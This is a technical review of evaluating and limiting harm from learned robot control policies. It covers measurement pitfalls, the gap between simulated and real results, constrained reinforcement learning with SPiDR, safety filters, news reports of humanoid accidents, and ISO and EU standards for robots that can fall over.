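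| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The difference on grass is three trials, which could easily be chance. Over all five terrains, successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100 with adversarial training, and the interval for the gap runs from about 15 to 37 points. This is good evidence that the training helped with ordinary difficulties such as slipping and tripping. The hardware trials included no adversary, so they do not show how the policy would cope with a new one. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot lasted about 15% longer under constant pushes after adversarial training, which is a smaller gain.

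Defences look less reliable in studies that change the attacker. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) examines attackers that have only recordings of a robot's behaviour, which need not come from the policy under attack. Adversarial training gave "inconsistent protection", and another defence reduced the harm but could lower performance when there was no attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that retrained agents in the video game StarCraft II were no longer robust when the attackers trained again and their number changed.

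Adversarial training seems to repair the weaknesses that the adversary finds, and sometimes related ones, but others may remain. Developers can check how far the repair extends by leaving some kinds of attack out of training and using them only for the final test.

### When the measurement is wrong

Running more trials does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents several such measurement errors in training a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. This single-author preprint covers one training run and no physical robot, so it cannot show how common the errors are. However, most of them follow from simple arithmetic that other developers can check against their own tests.

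The first error concerned a training gate, an automatic check of whether an agent is ready for a harder version of its task. The robot was supposed to lift one leg while standing on the other, and the gate raised the required height whenever the average error in joint angle was below 0.25 radians (14°). It did so seven times, about as fast as its settings allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the floor and its hip missed the target angle by about 1.03 radians (59°).

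Averaging had hidden the failure. If one of J joints misses by an angle e for a fraction ρ of the movement, it adds only this much to the average:

ρe / J

The error was averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, so a hip that was off by 1.03 radians for 30% of the movement added only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10, or about 0.03 radians, to the average. The hip would have had to be off by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, to reach the threshold by itself. Checking for falls did not help either, because a robot with both feet on the floor is unlikely to fall.

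Bora recommends checking the largest error among the joints that should move, and whether the lifted foot still presses on the ground. Developers should also record how often a gate holds training back, because a gate that never does so provides no information about whether the policy is good.

Tests of a finished policy should leave out the random variation that training adds to its commands, because this variation can hide failures. In one case, the training log showed a robot's foot reaching 61 to 69% of its target height, but without the variation the robot did not lift its foot at all. The variation had been tipping the foot onto its toe while the foot still carried much of the robot's weight.

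In the push test, the program reset all the simulated robots together, let them walk for a fixed time, and pushed them at the same moment. A push that changed their speed by 0.5 metres per second made 88% fall, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side made only 50% fall.

The robots had started together and walked with the same rhythm, so each push reached all of them at the same point in their stride. A weak push can topple a robot that has just shifted its weight onto one foot, while a stronger one may do less harm when both feet are on the ground. The test therefore measured the fall rate at one point in the stride, not the average over the stride. Adding robots would not have fixed this, because they would have been pushed at the same point too.

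Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than one stride. The left and right sides no longer gave different results, and stronger pushes now made more robots fall.

| Push | Fell while walking | Fell while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Even a correct average can hide a problem. One of Bora's programs looked for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, and it reported no falls even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction. A developer who claims that a robot withstands pushes from every direction has to report the result for the worst one.

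A success score can also leave out behaviour that matters to the people around a robot. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) reports that a robot trying to reach a target 2 cm wide often arrived near it and then circled it instead of stopping. A task-completion score would have missed this problem.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Thousands of real trials are expensive, so developers would like to run most tests in simulation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 check whether this works by testing the same policies in simulation and on real robots. They usually report the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if real success rises in a straight line with simulated success. Even when r is high, the simulation's predictions can still be wrong.

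| Policy | Success on the robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 75% |
| C | 90% | 65% |

The correlation is 0.96, yet a developer who trusted the simulator would choose B instead of C. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real success between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages over all policies. Here the simulator swaps B and C, which differ by 10 points, so the result is (0 + 10 + 10) / 3, or 6.7 points. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a third measure for surgical robots, the average of simulated minus real success. Here it is −13 points, so the simulator underestimates real success on average.

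Published correlations between simulated and real results are high for object handling. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated picking tests with 752 real picking tasks from RoboArena, a shared test of general-purpose robot policies, and found an r of 0.96. Its results for opening and closing things were less certain because there were fewer real attempts. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 over three tasks and four types of policy. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, reports 0.989 for eight policies, and the correlation rose as it ran more trials. Repeating the RoboArena tests for all eight policies took 100 hours of computing on one type of GPU.

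Simulated success rates are less reliable than the simulated ranking of policies. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in reality. Developers therefore have to measure each simulator's bias rather than apply a standard correction. With soft objects such as toys and rope, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that simulated success rose and fell with real success during training, even where the rates differed. In one task, both rates peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had dropped sharply by 7,000. Such a simulator can help developers decide which saved version to try on the robot. Some of the difference between simulated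 and real rates may be chance, since each version had only 16 to 27 trials.

A high correlation is easier to get when some policies are very good and others very bad. Developers often have to choose between two good policies, which is harder.

Most of these policies had also learned by imitating demonstrations, so they had no opportunity to learn to exploit errors in the simulator used to test them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in that simulator may have learned to exploit its errors, which would make the policy's score there too high. For example, Akkaya and colleagues' two block-turning policies scored almost equally in simulation but very differently on the real hand.

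Testing a policy in a second simulator is an easy way to catch some failures caused by errors in the first, as Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator showed. But if both simulators share an error, such as treating a ball as rigid, both will miss the failures it causes.

The correlation studies also measure ordinary success rather than rare accidents. A policy that drops a cup once in 200 attempts and one that throws it once in 200 attempts would have the same success rate. The usual number of real trials would probably reveal neither fault, and a simulator would reveal them only if it reproduced their cause and somebody measured the right quantity. Developers therefore also need protection while the robot is running, such as a safety filter that overrides dangerous commands.

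## What limits the harm a learned policy can do?

Testing cannot find every failure, so developers also try to limit the damage a failing robot can do. A safe controller should avoid breaking the robot's gears, overheating its motors, or injuring people nearby. Protecting the robot can conflict with protecting people. For example, a robot that swings out an arm to avoid a fall may save its own joints but hit a bystander. The reward penalties that protected the OP3's knees did not protect people.

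Size matters more for people than for the robot. A standing robot's centre of mass is roughly halfway up its body, so in a fall to the floor it releases about

energy = mass × 9.81 × half its height

| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP3 | 3.5 kg | 51 cm | 9 joules |
| Booster T1 | 30 kg | 1.2 m | 177 joules |
| A robot of adult size | 80 kg | 1.8 m | 706 joules |

The T1 is less than two and a half times as tall as the OP3 but falls with about 20 times the energy. Injury also depends on how abruptly the robot stops. If all 177 joules of the T1's fall went into something that compressed by 2 cm, the average force would be about 8,800 newtons. With padding that compressed by 10 cm, it would be about 1,800 newtons. In a real fall, the floor and the robot's body absorb part of the energy.

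### Putting a limit on cost

A penalty in the reward forces designers to guess how many points an accident is worth. If the penalty is too small, the agent accepts accidents for the sake of goals, and if it is too large, the agent may hardly move. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces this guess with a limit. The designers define a cost for each moment, such as 1 whenever the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

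maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J is the expected return, C is the expected sum of future costs, and d is the budget. A common method combines them into one score:

score = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price of one unit of cost. The program trains the policy to raise the score and keeps adjusting the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

Suppose a fast gait has a return of 100 and a cost of 20, a slow gait has a return of 80 and a cost of 5, and the designers set a budget of 10. If λ is 1, the fast gait scores 90 and the slow one 85, so training favours the fast gait. Its cost is 10 over budget, so with η = 0.1 the program raises λ to 2. The fast gait now scores 80 and the slow one 90, so training favours the slow gait.

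However, the budget applies to the average cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 attempts and 1,000 in the hundredth still meets a budget of 10. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) uses a stricter version. Its cost is 1 for every step outside a set of safe states, with no discounting. Any attempt that leaves the set has a cost of at least 1, so if the average cost is at most 0.01, no more than 1% of attempts can leave it.

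### Why a robot breaks a limit it met in simulation

If more unsafe behavior brings more reward, training pushes the policy up to the limit set on that behavior. The real robot then exceeds the limit if the simulator underestimates the unsafe behavior by any amount. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves with a small example that this can happen even when every simulated world is close to the real one.

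In their example, the agent makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the other gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost of the first state is 99. Suppose the bolder choice leads to that state with a probability of 55% in every simulated world but 60% in reality. If the budget is 54.45 (55% of 99), the bolder choice exactly meets the budget in simulation, and training selects it for its higher reward. In reality, its expected cost is 59.4, which is over budget. Domain randomisation does not help, because all the simulated worlds share the same error.

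Rabiei and colleagues calculate how much safety a policy can lose when it moves from a simplified model to a fuller one. Their policy sends targets to a conventional low-level controller. The simplified model assumes that the controller reaches each target at once, while the real one lags behind. The probability of staying safe throughout is then at least

1 − δ − L (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

Here δ is the risk allowed in training, e₀ is the initial tracking error, and D is the maximum total change in the targets. The lag depends on α, the share of the error that remains after each step, and on β, the error that each change of target adds. L measures how strongly these errors affect the robot's movement. With invented values of δ = 0.01, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.05, β = 0.1, D = 1 and α = 0.8, the guarantee falls from 99% to 91.5%. Smoother commands and a faster controller reduce the loss.

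The proof suits the drone that Rabiei and colleagues used as their test case, because a drone's tilt affects its position but not the other way around. A walking robot fits this one-way assumption less well because the ground pushes back on its joints.

### How SPiDR turns disagreement into a margin

SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization, adds a safety margin where the simulator is least reliable. It builds on this limit:

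real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γκ / (1 − γ)) × average gap

The gap is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real outcomes of one step. Unlike total variation, it accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. The number κ limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. As in the simulation lemma, small gaps at each step can add up to a large cost.

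Nobody can calculate the gap without data from the real robot. As and colleagues therefore estimate it from how much a group of simulators disagree:

1. The policy chooses a command in one simulated world.
2. The program gives the same state and command to several other simulators, each with different physics, and records the next state in each.
3. It calculates how much each part of the next state varies between simulators, and adds up these variances to get v.
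4. It replaces the cost with cost + w · v, where the weight w sets how cautious the policy should be.
5. Constrained reinforcement learning then continues as usual, with the new cost and the original budget.

If four simulators predict a joint angle of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 radians, the variance is 0.0002, and with a weight of 10 the penalty is only 0.002. If they predict 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the variance is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.2. The policy learns to avoid movements on which the simulators disagree this much, unless the reward outweighs the penalty. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, disagreement was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push determines which way it falls.

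In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the policies within their budgets, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

The safety guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The real robot behaves much like the average of the simulated ones, and the simulated ones do not differ too widely.
- A small change in the robot's state changes its expected future cost only by a limited amount. This is hard to ensure near a fall or collision, where a tiny difference can decide the outcome.
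- The simulators always disagree at least a little. If they all made the same prediction, v would be zero however wrong they were.
- Some policy can meet the budget even with the margin added, and the weight w is large enough for the margin to cover the real gap.

The main weakness is that disagreement does not reveal errors that all the simulators share, such as modeling the ball as rigid. The proof includes a separate term for mismatch that disagreement misses, but developers cannot measure that mismatch in simulation.

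### The race car and the four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena, and motion-capture cameras tracked its position. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so hitting an obstacle at twice the speed cost four times as much. The Go1 had to follow changing speed commands. Its cost was 1 whenever any joint went beyond 75% of its limit in either direction, because its legs can hit each other before a joint reaches the limit.

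The researchers tested each car policy five times and each Go1 policy ten times. SPiDR kept both robots within their limits. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both robots. On the car, it also did worse at the task because it often drove past the target, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. On the Go1, both methods' performance dropped by a similar amount from simulation to hardware.

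RAMU, an existing method for robust safety, followed the commands in only about 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The comparison gives SPiDR an advantage because RAMU trained in a single simulated world. As and colleagues point out that combining RAMU with domain randomisation might have worked better.

They also tried two simpler remedies for the car. Training with a smaller budget reduced the cost on the real car, but not by enough. In a test between simulators, ordinary domain randomisation still exceeded its limit after they widened the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Both results support putting the margin where the simulators disagree.

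As and colleagues recommend choosing w by starting with a large value on the real robot, then lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The claim of safety on first use therefore holds only if the starting value is large enough, and choosing that value requires some knowledge of how accurate the simulator is. The trials were also too few to reveal rare failures. The Go1's limit mainly protects the robot, and no part of the cost measures what would happen if a person stood in the robot's way.

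### Filters that override a command

SPiDR changes what the policy learns. A safety filter works while the robot is running, by replacing a command that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. One type uses a control barrier function h, a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − k) × h(current state)

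where k is between 0 and 1. The robot may approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets. If the policy's command breaks this rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does not.

Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. A suitable h is

h = distance − 0.5 − speed² / (2 × 2)

where the last term is the braking distance. If the robot is 1.2 metres away and moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, h is 0.45. With k = 0.1 and ten decisions a second, h may fall only to 0.405 at the next step. Continuing at the same speed would reduce it to 0.35, so the filter slows the robot to about 0.9 metres per second.

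The filter relies on an estimate of where the person is and a model of how the robot will respond. If a slippery floor halves the robot's deceleration, stopping from 1 metre per second takes 0.5 metres instead of 0.25, and the robot can end up 0.25 metres too close to the person. A filter therefore has its own reality gap, although its model can be simpler and its designers can add a margin for known errors.

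A predictive filter looks further ahead by using a model to check, before each command, whether a backup controller could still bring the robot safely to rest afterwards. The filter allows the command if it passes this check; otherwise the backup controller takes over and follows the last plan that passed. This avoids having to find a suitable h, but it requires fast calculation and a resting state that is safe.

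Both types are hard to build for a robot with many joints. Rabiei and colleagues attribute this to complicated dynamics and to limits on the motors, which may be too weak to carry out the correction. A filter can also take the robot into situations that its policy was not trained on, unless the simulation included the filter.

### Why a biped has no simple safe stop

A factory arm can usually stop and lock its joints, but a walking robot in the middle of a step may have to take another step to stay upright. A 1.2-metre robot with locked joints that has started to tip over the edge of its foot would go from 2° of tilt to 15° in about two-thirds of a second, if it is modelled as a weight on a stick. Cutting the power doesn't prevent the fall and leaves the robot unable to control how it lands.

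Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, warns in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers are trying to make the fall safer. Neura Robotics told Mint that if, for example, a knee stops responding, its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics has a new humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

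Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it would fall with less energy. But the robot has to detect the person in time, and it needs power and working knees to kneel. Neither report gives test results, such as how often the manoeuvre fails or how far from its feet the robot can land.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

Physical limits do not depend on predicting what a policy will do. A motor limited to 40 newton-metres at one end of a 40 cm limb can push with at most 100 newtons at the other end. This limits a steady push but not a blow, because a moving limb also carries energy:

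energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A limb that acts like a 2 kg weight carries 4 joules at 2 metres per second and 16 joules at 4 metres per second. A speed limit therefore softens a blow more than a torque limit does. But a biped may need a strong, fast step to avoid falling, so speed or torque limits low enough to make its legs harmless could make falls more common.

The safest option is to keep people away. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 1.28 metres and the robot 0.55, so they must start at least 1.83 metres apart to avoid a collision. If the robot is 1.2 metres tall and may fall towards the person, the gap must be about 3 metres. Few homes or shops have that much room. According to Mint, Agility's robots at a car-parts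 factory work inside a plexiglass cage.

### Accidents with humanoid robots

Nearly all documented accidents with humanoids are known from news reports based on video. These reports seldom establish the cause, or even whether a learned policy, a fixed routine or an operator was controlling the robot.

In the best-known case, a Unitree G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its spinning kick hit him in the abdomen, according to Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*. The boy was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim puts the force at about 100 newtons but does not explain how it was measured. Engineers maintained that the robot was working "as intended", according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. If they are right, a more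 reliable policy would still have performed the kick. Protecting the child required a barrier or a robot that stopped when he came near.

On 21 March 2026, at a show in Shaanxi Province, another Unitree robot approached the audience while swinging its arms and hit a boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two other cases. In September, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, but did not injure him. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a robot, which then moved towards him, making kicking motions. Adevărul notes that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could have caused the movements, so the video does not show that the robot decided to attack.

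Lim also mentions a robot that left its track at a sports event in China, probably in 2025, and hit a spectator. Lim doesn't give a cause for that collision either.

Other accidents harmed only the robot. In August 2026, a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*). On 22 October, Unitree's new H2-X fell during a side flip and lost part of a leg. Viewers blamed the movement software or the mechanical design, but neither explanation is established.

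Humanoid robot manufacturers told Mint that they knew of no case in which a humanoid robot had killed or seriously hurt someone. This is weak evidence of safety, because it comes from the companies and does not include how many hours the robots have spent near people.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, dates from February 2025 and covers safe design, risk reduction and information for users. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so the safety of a finished installation also depends on how a company uses the robot (ISO, 2025). The standard does not apply to household products or to service robots in places open to the public.

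It also does not address the risks of moving around, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard on balancing robots. That standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, an early stage. Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

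The new standard would not have covered the accidents at shows and in the shop. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, deals with physical contact between robots and people. According to ISO, its revised version was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

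None of these published scopes mentions learned control, so they leave open how a manufacturer should show that a neural network is reliable enough and whether a retrained policy needs a new assessment. ZDNet Korea reports that ISO has also formed a working group on humanoid datasets, and Franklin expects the group to discuss data requirements for safe and reliable AI.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or customer requires them. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets the legal requirements and, as adopted, applies from January 2027. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, can presume its product meets the requirements the standard covers. In January 2026, the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) listed the draft standard for balancing robots under the regulation,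 but not as harmonised.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess systems that perform a safety function and have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly includes a safety system that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear whether it includes a policy like the OP3's, whose network stays fixed once training ends. The requirement also depends on whether the learned policy performs a safety function. A wheeled robot can stop safely with a conventional brake whatever its policy does, while an 80 kg biped may rely on its policy alone to avoid falling on someone.
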